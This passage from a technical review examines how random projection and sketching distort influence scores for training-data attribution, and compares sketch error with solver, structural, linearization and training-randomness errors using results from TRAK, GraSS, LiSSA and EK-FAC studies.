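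Patil and LeJeune prove a similar split for the prediction error of sketched regressions. The error equals that of the full regression at damping μ plus a variance term that falls as 1/K. Subtracting the error of a single sketch from twice the error of a two-sketch average cancels the variance term, which gives an estimate of the full regression's error at damping μ without fitting that regression.

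A larger undamped sketch can also do worse because, by the variance formula, leakage grows as m approaches the rank R of F. If the nonzero eigenvalues of F all equal 1, a query whose gradient lies outside the range of F has an exact score of zero. For m below R, its leakage has variance m/(R(R − m)) when both gradients have length one, which grows without limit as m approaches R. With R = 5,000, the standard deviation is 0.014 at m = 2,500 and 0.099 at m = 4,900, then returns to 0.014 by m = 10,000. Damping removes the peak because it keeps the smallest eigenvalues of the projected matrix away from zero.

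### Sketching examples instead of parameters

Estimating F from a random sample of m training examples compresses the data instead of the parameters, so it causes the inversion bias described earlier, which makes the undamped inverse too large on average.

The two biases have a common source. Another theorem from LeJeune and colleagues shows that when the sketch mixes or samples the data randomly enough, the damped inverse behaves like (μ/λ)(F + μI)⁻¹, with μ from the same equation. This is μ/λ times the result for projected parameters. In the three-eigenvalue example, the weights change from 1.00, 0.50 and 0.33 to 1.00, 0.62 and 0.45. Sketching the examples raises the weights of curved directions, whereas projecting the parameters mostly lowers the weights of flat ones. The weights have the same proportions under both methods, so B again overtakes A, by 0.65 to 0.62.

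Multiplying the sketched curvature by m/(m − D(λ)) before adding the damping corrects the bias. Dereziński, Pilanci and colleagues prove that this correction is exact for their special sketch when the gradient is computed in full and only the curvature is sketched, as in an influence score. Without damping, the factor becomes m/(m − d), which is nearly the same as the exact factor for a Gaussian sketch, m/(m − d − 1).

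Averaging becomes much more useful after this rescaling. In their paper on sparse sketches, Dereziński and colleagues show that an undamped sketch with random-sign or similar entries needs m of order d + √d/ε to reduce the bias to ε. Reducing the error of a single sketch to ε takes m of order d/ε². For 10,000 parameters and ε = 1%, with the constants set to one, reducing the bias takes 20,000 rows and reducing the single-sketch error takes 100 million.

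A plain random subset of the training data is harder to correct, because each example is either in the sample or missing from it. Niu, Liao and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Bias in Inverting Random Sampling Matrices with Application to SSN* that each sampled example needs its own correction. If all examples are equally likely to be drawn and F is the empirical Fisher, their formula multiplies an example's contribution to the curvature by m/(m − t), where m is the number of sampled examples and t is the example's damped self-influence. With m = 1,000, the factor is 1.11 for a self-influence of 100 and 2 for a self-influence of 500.

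Unusual examples need a larger correction factor because they contribute much of the curvature in their own direction. If a sample misses such an example, the estimated inverse curvature is much too large in that direction. A single factor for the whole matrix corrects for the average example but doesn't remove this error.

The individual correction is somewhat circular because it uses the self-influences that the curvature was meant to help compute. But Niu and colleagues show that using approximate self-influences increases the bias only slightly. They also prove that a single factor is enough if a randomized Hadamard transform mixes the examples before sampling, because mixing spreads self-influence almost evenly across the rows.

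## Do the top-ranked training examples stay the same after projection?

Most uses of attribution depend on the order of the scores, not their size. A researcher tracing a harmful answer reads the ten or hundred highest-scoring training examples, and a data filter removes everything above a cutoff. If projection halved every score, the top ten would stay the same. The order changes when the sketch's noise exceeds the gaps between scores, or when projection shrinks some scores more than others.

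### How TRAK ranks examples

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, has five steps:

1. Replace the model's output with a linear approximation around the trained parameters. (For a classifier, the output is the log-odds of the correct class.) Training then becomes a regression whose features are the gradients of the output.
2. Project each gradient to m numbers.
3. Estimate how the query's output would change if the regression left out one example, using a formula that needs no retraining.
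4. Repeat this for several independently trained models, with a new projection for each, and average the scores.
5. Shrink the scores towards zero and set the smallest to zero, on the assumption that only a few examples matter.

Because of step 4, averaging over models also averages over sketches. Averaging ten models reduces both projection noise and training noise by a factor of about three, so we can't infer from the improvement how noisy a single sketch was.

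*Imperfect Influence, Preserved Rankings* (Tong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) analyses the errors from the first three steps. The formula in step 3 divides an inverse-curvature score by one minus the example's leverage, but TRAK normally omits this divisor. The leverages sum to m, so they average m/n for n training examples. If m is 512 and n is 50,000, the average divisor is 0.99 and omitting it hardly matters. The omission matters more when m is close to n.

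### Related and unrelated examples

Tong and colleagues define the true influence of a training example as the change in the query's output after retraining without that example. They compare two extreme cases, a related one where the query is the training example itself and an unrelated one where the query is independent of the training data.

The theory assumes that a model of the same form, with a true parameter vector β*, generated the labels. Without projection, the related influence is of order ‖β*‖²/n, while the unrelated influence is at most about ‖β*‖/n. Projection multiplies the related score by about m/d and the bound on unrelated scores by √(m/d), which is a smaller reduction, so the gap between them narrows.

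Both factors follow from a short calculation for a flat spectrum. If g = F^{1/2}y and g' = F^{1/2}y', the exact undamped score is yᵀy' and the projected score is yᵀΠy', where Π projects onto a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional space. This subspace captures a share m/d of the squared length of y, so the self-influence is multiplied by m/d. For an unrelated y', the score is typically proportional to the length of Πy, which shrinks only by a factor of √(m/d).

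The theory was tested on a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters and ‖β*‖² = 100. The table applies the scaling rules to the three sketch sizes in that simulation, with all constants set to one.

| Sketch size m | Related score, relative to no projection | Unrelated score, relative to no projection | Ratio of related to unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 150 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 8.7 |
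| 100 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

In the simulation, projected scores shrank and became less correlated with true influence as m fell. Examples with small true influence had the largest relative errors. Tong and colleagues describe the remaining difference between related and unrelated scores at m = 50 as quite small. Further simulations confirmed that related scores scale with m and unrelated scores with √m.

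The paper's ranking tests on real images leave out the projection. For CIFAR-10, Tong and colleagues trained a logistic regression with 1,728 parameters on shrunken images and compared the approximate rankings with those from retraining. The approximation used only linearization and the leave-one-out formula. It found the same top example as retraining for 67 of 100 queries, and its top ten included 73% of the true top ten. The two methods did not produce the same top five in the same order for any query.

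These figures measure the errors that would remain even with a perfect sketch. Most of the loss came from linearization, since adding the leave-one-out formula hardly changed the overlap. The top 50 lists overlapped by 79%, but two random lists would overlap by 50% on average if the candidates were the 100 training images the paper sampled for its correlations.

### Does the sketch have to grow with the model?

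Tong and colleagues conclude that m must be much larger than d/‖β*‖² for related scores to stand out. The theorem's assumptions limit how large this ratio can be, although the requirement looks far stricter than one based on the effective dimension because d is in the billions for a language model.

The theorem assumes well-conditioned curvature, with every eigenvalue of the average gradient outer product at least a constant times 1/‖β*‖². The d eigenvalues therefore sum to at least a constant times d/‖β*‖². Their sum is also the average squared length of a gradient, which the theorem assumes grows no faster than a power of log n, so d/‖β*‖² can't grow faster than a power of log n either. In the simulation this ratio is 2, and the smallest sketch size is 25 times larger.

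Neural networks violate the assumption of well-conditioned curvature. All d eigenvalues can be positive only if there are at least as many training examples as parameters. Measured spectra also decay fast. Klochkov and Liu estimate that the largest eigenvalue of Llama-1 is nearly 300 million times the average.

This decay reduces the predicted shrinkage. With a flat spectrum and no damping, projecting 7 billion parameters to 4,096 numbers would reduce self-influence to less than a millionth of its value. For Llama-1 with a damping of 5, the same projection raises the effective damping to at most about 15, so self-influence would keep at least a third of its value on average. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how large the sketch must be.

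### Noise when there are many candidates

The theorem compares one related example with one unrelated example, but a search must find a few related examples in an entire dataset, where even rare errors can fill the top of the list.

Suppose two different examples each have a damped self-influence of 100, the sketch size is 4,096, and the effective dimension is well below that. If their gradients are perpendicular after applying the damped inverse, the projection noise in their score has a standard deviation of at most 100/√4,096, or about 1.56. If the noise reaches this level and is roughly normal, and a million training examples have a true score of zero on some query, nearly 700 of them would score above 5 by chance. An example with a true score of 5 would probably miss the top hundred, but one with a true score of 10 would still stand out. Increasing the sketch size to 16,384 would halve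 the noise, and an example with a true score of 5 would then stand out too.

The noise also grows with the square root of the training example's self-influence. It could reach 15.6 for an unrelated example with a self-influence of 10,000, and about a quarter of such examples would then score above 10. Outliers are a problem even without projection. *GraSS* notes that influence functions often select error messages, ASCII codes or repeated words because their gradients are unusually large. Sketch noise can push more of these outliers to the top of the ranking.

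### Deleting influential malware files

In an early test of a projected ranking, Wojnowicz and colleagues ranked the training files of a malware classifier with their sketched version of Cook's distance, deleted about 10% of the files, and retrained. Accuracy on a separate test set fell from 99.47% to 90.24% when they deleted the highest-ranked files, but only to 99.45% when they deleted the same number at random.

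Deleting the top 23,000 files, or 1%, moved the model's coefficients six times as far as deleting 23,000 random files, so the ranking clearly found files that mattered as a group. The evidence for the very top of the ranking is weaker, because deleting the top 23 files moved the coefficients only 4% further than deleting 23 random ones. However, deleting 23 random files, out of more than 2 million, moved the coefficients almost as far as deleting 23,000 random files. The refitted coefficients probably vary for reasons unrelated to the deleted files, which would hide the effect of deleting a small group.

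Some of the nine-point fall in measured accuracy could reflect better predictions scored against wrong test labels. An automatic system labelled both the training and test files, and the highest-ranked files were more likely to be mislabelled. Of the 151 highest-ranked files that were labelled clean and had a reputation rating, only 5% came from highly trusted sources, compared with 31% of files with lower influence. Wojnowicz and colleagues point out that if the test set contains the same labelling errors, removing mislabelled training files can lower measured accuracy while improving true accuracy.

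The paper's two independent projections also ranked the training examples almost identically, partly because they shared the same prediction errors. This result doesn't carry over to influence scores for neural networks, where both gradients are usually sketched.

### What the LDS misses

Later work on projection mostly used the LDS. It tests sums of scores over thousands of examples, so it is not very sensitive to changes at the top of the ranking.

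Across all training subsets of a given size, the sums of exact scores and the sums of sketched scores have the same correlation, r, as the individual scores. If the sketch's errors are unrelated to the retrained models' outputs, the sketch multiplies the LDS by about r. As r decreases, the overlap between the exact and sketched top lists falls much faster than the LDS. The table assumes normally distributed scores and an LDS of 0.40 for exact scores.

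| Correlation of sketched with exact scores | LDS | Overlap of top 10 out of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 61% |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 47% |
| 0.78 | 0.31 | 27% |

About four of the top ten examples would change, even though the LDS would fall only from 0.40 to 0.38. More of the top ten would stay the same if a few examples scored far above the rest, as might happen when a dataset contains near-copies of the query.

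### Compressed gradients in neural networks

*GraSS* compared several ways of compressing gradients, tuning the damping separately for each method and size. The table shows the LDS for a standard random projection and a random mask. For GPT-2, the standard projection is LoGRA's two-sided method, and the mask also works on each side separately.

| Model | Sketch sizes | LDS with standard projection | LDS with random mask |
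|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 2,048 / 4,096 / 8,192 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.38 / 0.41 / 0.43 |
| ResNet-9 | 2,048 / 4,096 / 8,192 | 0.42 / 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.37 / 0.41 / 0.42 |
| Music Transformer | 2,048 / 4,096 / 8,192 | 0.29 / 0.36 / 0.40 | 0.13 / 0.15 / 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | 256 / 1,024 / 4,096 per layer | 0.12 / 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.10 / 0.15 / 0.24 |

The first three models used TRAK averaged over ten trained networks, so their results are less noisy than a single network's. Performance on the digit network levelled off, but doubling the sketch size to 8,192 still improved performance on the Music Transformer, which generates piano music.

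For GPT-2, the LDS at 1,024 dimensions was 78% of its value at 4,096. If the larger sketch were exact and the smaller one differed only by independent noise, the two top-ten lists would share about three examples, as in the last row of the previous table. This estimate is rough because the larger sketch also has errors and the damping differs between the two sizes.

The random mask has no useful theoretical guarantee, yet it matched LoGRA on GPT-2 at the largest size. On the Music Transformer, it did much worse than the standard projection. *GraSS* doesn't explain why masks work as well as they do. Two methods with equal LDS don't necessarily select the same examples. When both methods' predictions correlate only weakly with the retrained outputs, as here, they can agree with each other closely or hardly at all.

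The paper's faster alternative to LoGRA, called FactGraSS, combines a mask with a sparse projection. At 4,096 dimensions per layer, it has three steps:

1. Keep 128 random entries of a layer's input activations and 128 of its output gradients.
2. Multiply these to get a partial gradient with 16,384 entries.
3. Add or subtract each entry into one of 4,096 randomly chosen totals.

On GPT-2, this took about a third of LoGRA's compression time and had almost the same LDS at every size. On Llama-3.1, it compressed gradients more than 2.5 times as fast, but the whole process of computing and storing them was only about 17% faster.

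None of these experiments measured how many of a language model's top-ranked training examples stay the same when only the projection's random seed changes. The LDS results are consistent with substantial turnover in the top ten.

### Tuning the damping with the sketch size

Damping also affects the ranking. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* found that both TRAK and LoGRA became more sensitive to damping as the sketch grew.

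To avoid the retraining that tuning by LDS requires, the paper proposes a substitute that needs only the trained model. For a query gradient g', define

t_k = g'ᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏFg' and ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃).

ξ always lies between 0 and 1. Along each eigenvector of F, the terms in t₁, t₂ and t₃ differ only by powers of σ_j + λ. When λ is much larger than every eigenvalue, these factors are nearly equal and ξ is close to 1. With less damping the factors differ more, and ξ can be much smaller. The rule is to compute ξ for a set of queries and choose the λ that brings the average closest to 0.5. A projected version uses the projected gradients and matrix instead, so it can choose λ separately for each sketch size.

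The rule is partly empirical. The paper proves that increasing the damping improves a correlation closely related to the LDS as long as ξ stays below another quantity. But computing that quantity requires retraining, so the paper replaces it with the constant 0.5. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, because ξ changes quickly with λ in that range.

The rule generally gave a good LDS in six settings, and in many cases it was close to the best possible. The settings included unprojected logistic regression and projections of ResNet-9 and the Music Transformer to 4,096 dimensions. Setting λ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues worked less consistently.

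Better damping can improve the average LDS and still change which examples rank highest. If a researcher retunes the damping λ for each sketch size, the top-ranked lists differ because of both the new damping and the new projection. Isolating the projection noise requires keeping the sketch size and λ fixed and changing only the random seed.

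## How large is sketch error beside the other errors in an influence score?

Rerunning a projection with a new seed measures its noise, but the noise only matters if it is large compared with the other errors in the score. An influence score is the last in a series of approximations to the effect of retraining:

| Quantity | New error compared with the row above |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing an example, averaged over many training runs | – |
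| Effect in a single training run | Random initialization and batch order |
| Effect on a fine-tuned copy that stays close to the trained model | A different target from retraining |
| Exact damped influence score | Linearization |
| Score from an approximate F | Structural assumptions, limited data |
| Printed score | Solver or sketch |

It is easiest to measure these errors from the bottom row upwards, because there we can compare an approximation with an exact answer.

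### Minibatch noise in LiSSA

To find u = (F + λI)⁻¹g, the iterative solver LiSSA repeats the step

u_t = u_{t−1} − η[(F_t + λI)u_{t−1} − g],

where η is the step size and F_t is the curvature matrix of a fresh minibatch. This is stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic function with its minimum at u. Klochkov and Liu prove that if η is below 1/(σ₁ + λ), where σ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of F, the average over many runs approaches u. The error of this average shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ηλ per step. For a single run, they bound the mean squared error by

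(1 − δ)ᵗ(2|u₀ − u|² + |u|²) + η²V/δ.

Here V is the average squared length of (F_t − F)u, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that exists only if the minibatches are large enough. The first term is the convergence error, which falls with the number of steps. The second is the sampling error, which more steps do not reduce but larger batches do, because they reduce V. With the recommended settings, δ is about 2ηλ. The paper's simplified bound omits the factor 1/δ, which is about 200 for Llama-1 at a damping of 5, so it makes the sampling error look much smaller than the theorem guarantees.

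The minimum batch size is about twice the trace of F divided by σ₁. Smaller batches fail because their curvature is much steeper than the full dataset's. Each example contributes its own steep directions, so a batch of b examples can have an eigenvalue of about the trace of F divided by b. If this is well above σ₁, a step size that suits F overshoots on the minibatch. Klochkov and Liu construct a case in which the average over runs converges to the right answer while the mean squared error of a single run grows without limit.

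For the paper's three language models, the minimum is between 30 and 200 tokens, less than a typical training sequence. For the image classifier ResNet-18, it is about 100 images. The paper lists a minimum of 5 images for ResNet-50, but its formula gives about 90.

Meeting the minimum only prevents divergence. For Llama-1, 1,000 steps of size 0.0005 leave the average result with at most 8% of its starting error. By a rough calculation for normally distributed gradients, the noise in a score is at most about 1/√b times the geometric mean of the two damped self-influences, where b is the batch size in tokens. Projection noise has the same form, with the sketch size m in place of b. The limit on minibatch noise is 14% of that mean for 50 tokens and about 2% for 2,048 tokens, the batch size Klochkov and Liu used in their experiment with paraphrased sentences. The actual noise is usually well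 below this limit, because LiSSA averages over hundreds of minibatches along flat directions.

Some reported failures of LiSSA probably come from poor settings. *HYPERINF* (Zhou, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) tested LiSSA on random matrices and found that it often drifted far from the exact inverse, converging only in limited cases, such as when the matrix was an average over many samples. The version the paper describes has no adjustable step size, so it diverges whenever the matrix has an eigenvalue above 2. If the matrix is the average of the outer products of N standard normal vectors in d dimensions, its largest eigenvalue is about (1 + √(d/N))², which is above 2 unless N is at least about six times d.

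### The PBRF as a test of the solver

Klochkov and Liu checked LiSSA against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which Bae and colleagues introduced in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* The PBRF is the result of fine-tuning the trained model to minimize a sum of three terms:

- a Bregman divergence, averaged over the training data, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved;
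- the loss on the training example of interest, multiplied by a small weight ε;
- λ/2 times the squared distance from the trained parameters.

If h is the new output on an example, h₀ the original output and ℓ the loss, the divergence is ℓ(h) − ℓ(h₀) − (h − h₀)ᵀ∇ℓ(h₀). Subtracting the linear term puts the divergence's minimum at the trained model, even if training stopped early. The curvature at that minimum is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix. For small ε, the parameters therefore shift by −ε(F + λI)⁻¹g, so the damped influence score is exactly the first-order effect that the PBRF defines.

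Klochkov and Liu compared LiSSA scores with the PBRF on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using 25 training images and 500 test images from ImageNet. For some training images, the two closely matched. For others, both were too close to zero to distinguish. In the remaining cases, both were large but disagreed, which Klochkov and Liu attribute to fine-tuning moving the model too far for a quadratic approximation.

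That explanation is somewhat surprising, because with ε set to 10⁻⁸ and a damping of 5, the predicted shift in the parameters is at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ times the length of the gradient. Noise is another possible cause. The fine-tuning used the same batch size, learning rate and number of steps as LiSSA, and if the ResNet-50 runs really used batches of 5, that was far below the minimum.

In a further test on ResNet-18, Klochkov and Liu isolated the effect of batch size. They ran 1,000 steps with batches of 200, 100 and 10 images, averaging ten runs for batches of 10 to use as much data as with the recommended size of 100. The scores still settled more slowly with batches of 10.

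### Limited data and sampled labels

Even an exact solver's result depends on the data that define F. Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, split the total error in two. The statistical error is the gap between the exact influence computed from n examples and the influence that unlimited data would give. The computational error is the gap between the solver's output and that exact influence. For generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, they prove that the squared statistical error falls as 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. If the solver's mean squared error is ε, the total is at most 8ε plus a term of this size, so once 8ε is well below that term, a more accurate solver barely lowers the bound.

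This changes which solver is best. On a fixed dataset, the work needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε for plain stochastic gradient descent, but only with the logarithm of 1/ε for a variance-reduced version. Bringing the total error down to ε also takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, and the faster solver has to process them all, so the work grows at about the same rate for both. Truncated low-rank approximation does worse when the eigenvalues decay slowly. If they fall as the inverse square of their rank, reducing the total squared error tenfold takes 100 times the work instead of 10. This disadvantage disappears when the eigenvalues decay exponentially.

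The theory does not cover neural networks, and Fisher and colleagues' tests on small transformers gave mixed results. On a question-answering task, the error fell by a factor of 10 as the number of training examples rose from 40 to 300. On a text-continuation task, the error was very noisy and barely changed with the number of examples. The variance-reduced solver was about as accurate as plain stochastic gradient descent in these tests.

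Statistical error does not matter if the question is only how the actual training set affected a model. But a similar error arises when F is computed from a subset of that training set. Estimating the Fisher matrix adds more randomness, because implementations usually sample only one label per input from the model's predictions.

Both effects are probably small for large samples. With a million independently sampled tokens, the correction for inversion bias would be at most about 0.8% for Llama-1 at a damping of 5. Tokens from the same passage are not independent, so the true error would be somewhat larger.

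How accurately the Fisher matrix substitutes for the Hessian is a separate question. Lev and Wilson (2026) analyse it for large samples in *Influence Estimation in Statistical Models Using the Fisher Information Matrix*.

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

Structural assumptions can cause much larger errors. The gradient of a single layer is the Kronecker product of the layer's input activations a and the gradient e at its outputs, so the layer's Fisher matrix is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ eeᵀ. K-FAC, the method that EK-FAC refines, replaces this with (the average of aaᵀ) ⊗ (the average of eeᵀ), which is correct if activations and output gradients are independent. It also sets all curvature between different layers to zero.

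For a layer with one input and one output, suppose a² and e² are both 2 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest. The true curvature, the average of a²e², is 2, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets 1. EK-FAC corrects this by replacing each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient component along its eigenvector, which gives 2. In larger layers, the eigenvectors may also be wrong, and EK-FAC doesn't change them. Convolutional layers require two more assumptions, about how gradients at different positions in an image are related.

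Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, measured what these assumptions cost. Their method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC as a preconditioner for LiSSA:

u_t = u_{t−1} − α(F_EK + λI)⁻¹[(F_t + λI)u_{t−1} − g'],

where F_EK is EK-FAC's matrix, α is the step size and g' is the query gradient. Starting from zero with α = 1, the first step gives EK-FAC's answer. Later steps correct it using products with the actual curvature, so the result approaches the exact damped inverse. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while LiSSA can take thousands.

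Wang and colleagues compared the methods on two regression datasets, three image datasets and a fine-tuned GPT-2. They used the same damping for EK-FAC and ASTRA, so differences in the linear datamodeling score (LDS) come mainly from how each method computes the inverse. ASTRA scored higher in almost every setting. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several trained models. The largest improvement was for the convolutional network ResNet-9, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC.

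If that whole gap came from errors unrelated to the retrained outputs, EK-FAC's scores would correlate with the accurate ones at only about 0.42. In the *GraSS* experiments, increasing the sketch size for ResNet-9 from 2,048 to 8,192 raised the LDS only from 0.42 to 0.48. The two papers' set-ups differ, but EK-FAC's structural error appears to be much larger here than the error that a moderately larger sketch removes.

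Averaging over models also helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC, as we would expect if EK-FAC's errors are similar in every model and so do not average out.

A method can also avoid structural assumptions and accept more noise. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes K copies of a model with random perturbations of the training objective, then scores influence by the covariance between two examples' losses across the copies. For two unrelated examples, a covariance estimated from K copies has a relative noise of about 1/√K, just as a projection to m dimensions has a relative noise of about 1/√m. K has to be small because each copy requires fine-tuning. Yet on ResNet-9, DAUNCE (which divides the covariance by the two standard deviations to get a correlation) had an LDS similar to or higher than EK-FAC's, and higher than that of two methods based on random projection. This comparison doesn't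 separate sketch noise from the projection methods' other errors.

Conversely, a precise solver does not help if it inverts the wrong matrix. Zhou and colleagues use an iteration that reliably converges to the inverse, but they apply it to a smaller matrix that equals the true curvature only if the columns of each layer's gradient are independent and identically distributed. This assumption can cause a large error even though the solver adds little numerical error.

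### Linearization and damping

Even an accurate inverse leaves the LDS far below 1. Part of the gap comes from noise in the retrained models. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-2, ten on each of 100 data subsets. If the ratio of retraining noise to differences between subsets were the same as in Vary and colleagues' image experiment, a perfect method would score about 0.86.

Linearization probably accounts for some of the rest. The score assumes that the loss on the query changes in proportion to the weight of the training example, and the Gauss-Newton matrix treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. Fisher and colleagues prove that, for generalized linear models, the error from reweighting vanishes as the dataset grows and the added weight shrinks. No comparable guarantee exists for deep networks. Linearization was the main source of ranking error in Tong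 and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment.

Whether damping is an error depends on the target. In the PBRF, λ is part of the definition and sets how strongly fine-tuning holds the parameters in place. Ordinary retraining has no such term, so a damped score only approximates the effect of retraining. Wang and colleagues base λ on the training run. Training for K steps at learning rate r hardly moves the parameters along directions with curvature well below 1/(rK), and a damping of 1/(rK) limits the movement in a similar way.

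Stopping the LiSSA solver after J steps of size η also adds damping, of about 1/(ηJ). For Llama-1, with a step size of 0.0005, 1,000 steps add about 2 to the damping of 5, and 200 steps add about 10. A projection to 4,096 dimensions adds at most about 10. An unfinished solver and a small sketch can therefore cause similar biases, and both reduce the weight of flat directions.

### Do flat directions matter?

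Findings from research on sketching and retraining seem to conflict about flat directions. Hu and colleagues show theoretically that a sketch can approximate the damped score even if it very poorly represents directions with curvature far below the damping. Schioppa and colleagues went further and kept only the leading directions, which often improved detection of mislabelled data.

Wang and colleagues found that low-curvature directions matter for predicting retraining. On two small image datasets, they restricted the solution to directions with eigenvalues above 0.1, then 0.01, and so on down to 0.00001. Keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially. The LDS also kept rising after the solver had converged along the high-curvature directions, because the solution was still improving along flatter ones.

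The disagreement is partly about what ignoring a direction means. A sketch can misjudge the curvature of a flat direction but still keep the gradient component along it, whereas the restriction that Wang and colleagues tested removes that component, as truncation does. They also used a damping of only 0.0001. An eigenvalue of 0.01 is a hundred times that, and under the theory of Hu and colleagues, a sketch must also preserve a direction with that eigenvalue.

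The results are therefore compatible, but they leave open how much damping best predicts retraining for large language models. The choice of damping strongly affects the sketch size. Lowering Llama-1's damping from 5 to 0.05 would raise the upper limit on its effective dimension from 8,000 to 800,000. A projection accurate at the higher damping could miss most of the directions that matter at the lower damping.

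### Training randomness

The debate about whether influence functions work for deep networks began with comparisons to retraining. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi reported that the scores matched leave-one-out retraining poorly as networks became deeper and wider. Klochkov and Liu say the paper also criticized LiSSA for failing to converge on large networks, so the errors could have come from this solver as well as from influence functions themselves.

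Bae and colleagues replied that influence functions estimate the PBRF, not the effect of retraining. A retrained network starts from a new random initialization or processes its batches in a different order, so it can end far from the original even on the same data. The PBRF starts from the trained model and stays near it, which removes most of this randomness. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues more generally that researchers should specify the target separately from the method that approximates it. It adds that when a system keeps learning from new data, changing one example can also change which data the system encounters later.

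The reply defends the formula, but many uses of attribution still depend on what would happen after retraining. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested whether the effect of removing a training example can be distinguished from training noise. They trained ten small convolutional networks with and without each training example, and took the last five checkpoints of each run. The datasets had 150 images of handwritten digits and 500 CIFAR-10 images. For each combination of training image and test image, they tested whether the average effect differed from zero. The table shows the average p-values, which are higher when noise is larger relative to the effect.

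| Dataset and score | New initialization | New batch order only |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, leave-one-out retraining | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| Digits, influence functions | 0.352 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, leave-one-out retraining | 0.692 | 0.487 |
| CIFAR-10, influence functions | 0.575 | 0.484 |

A well-calibrated test on pure noise would give an average p-value of 0.5, so averages above 0.5 suggest the test is only a rough guide. Even so, initialization added more noise than batch order, and for most CIFAR-10 pairs neither retraining nor influence functions found a stable effect. Noise was also greater in more complex models. On the digits, when only the batch order changed, the average p-value for retraining rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.786 for a vision transformer.

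On the digits, influence scores averaged over training runs showed no correlation with the average effects of leaving an example out and retraining. They did correlate with the effect of taking one extra training step on the example, which fits the argument that influence functions describe small changes around a trained model. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using attribution only for pairs whose effects are large compared with the noise. Such pairs were rare but appeared in most of their experiments.

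A score can have low variance and still be inaccurate. On the digits with new initializations, the cosine similarity between two gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the retraining effect it was meant to estimate. A sketched score that barely changes between seeds could be equally misleading.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) try to predict how the distribution of a model's outputs over training runs depends on the dataset. An example can then be influential because it makes the outputs more variable, even if it leaves their average unchanged. They also derive influence functions as a limit of differentiating through training, without assuming that the loss is convex. This connects the formula to retraining in a way the PBRF does not, although the connection concerns a distribution of models.

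### When sketch error dominates

The variances of independent errors add, so a sketch error a third as large as all the other errors combined increases the total by about 5%, and one of equal size increases it by 41%. For two unrelated examples with damped self-influences of 100, a projection to 4,096 dimensions adds noise of at most about 1.6. If their score has a standard deviation of 5 across training runs, the projection raises this to at most 5.2. A larger sketch would then reduce the total error very little, and training several models would help much more.

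For questions about a particular trained model, variation between training runs does not count as error. If the target is the PBRF and the solver has converged, a sketch error of 1.6 may be the largest remaining error, and it can change which examples rank highest in a search through a large dataset.

Structural error can also be larger than sketch error, as it probably is for EK-FAC on ResNet-9. Sketch error is generally negligible for predicting the results of retraining when the sketch is many times larger than the effective dimension and the damping accounts for any bias. It is likely to dominate when the sketch is close to or below the effective dimension, or when the conclusion depends on a few top-ranked examples for one fixed model.

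## How can sketch error be measured when the exact score is unknown?

Researchers who sketch an influence score usually have no exact score to compare it with. They can still estimate its error by redrawing the sketch, changing its size or leaving part of it out. The available methods detect different errors:

| Method | Detects | Misses | Extra cost | Use for influence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
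| Repeated sketches | Variance | Bias | One full sketch per repeat | Direct |
| Comparing sketch sizes | Bias from projection | Errors that don't depend on m | Small if the smaller sketch is part of the larger | Direct |
| Leave-one-out error estimate | Error in a low-rank copy of F | Effect on the inverse | Almost none | Needs converting |
| Jackknife | Variance | Bias | Small | Needs adapting |
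| Bootstrap | Variance | Most of the bias | Hundreds of small recalculations | Needs adapting |
| Adaptive trace estimation | Error in a trace | Error in individual scores | Extra products with F | Only for the effective dimension |

### Repeated sketches

The most general check is to repeat the calculation with fresh random seeds. Suppose five independent sketches give a training example scores of 31, 36, 29, 34 and 35. The mean is 33.0 and the standard deviation is 2.9, so the standard error of the mean is 2.9/√5, or 1.3. Five results give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the mean rather than the usual 2.0. The interval here is 33.0 ± 3.6.

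If the noise is Gaussian, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times an estimate based on five sketches. With 20 sketches, the range narrows to 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate. Pooling estimates from many pairs of examples also helps, especially if the pairs have similar self-influences and therefore similar noise.

This check works for every kind of sketch, including random masks and two-sided projections. Each repeat needs new projections and a new m-by-m inverse, but not new gradients if the researcher applies all the projections before discarding each gradient. The interval covers only what changes between runs, so it leaves out the sampling error if all five runs estimate F from the same sample of training data. It is also an interval around the average sketched score, which can differ from the exact score because of bias.

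### Comparing sketch sizes

When m is well above the effective dimension, projection bias is roughly proportional to 1/m, so doubling m halves it. If doubling m raises the average score from 32 to 33, the remaining bias should be about 1, which puts the exact score near 34.

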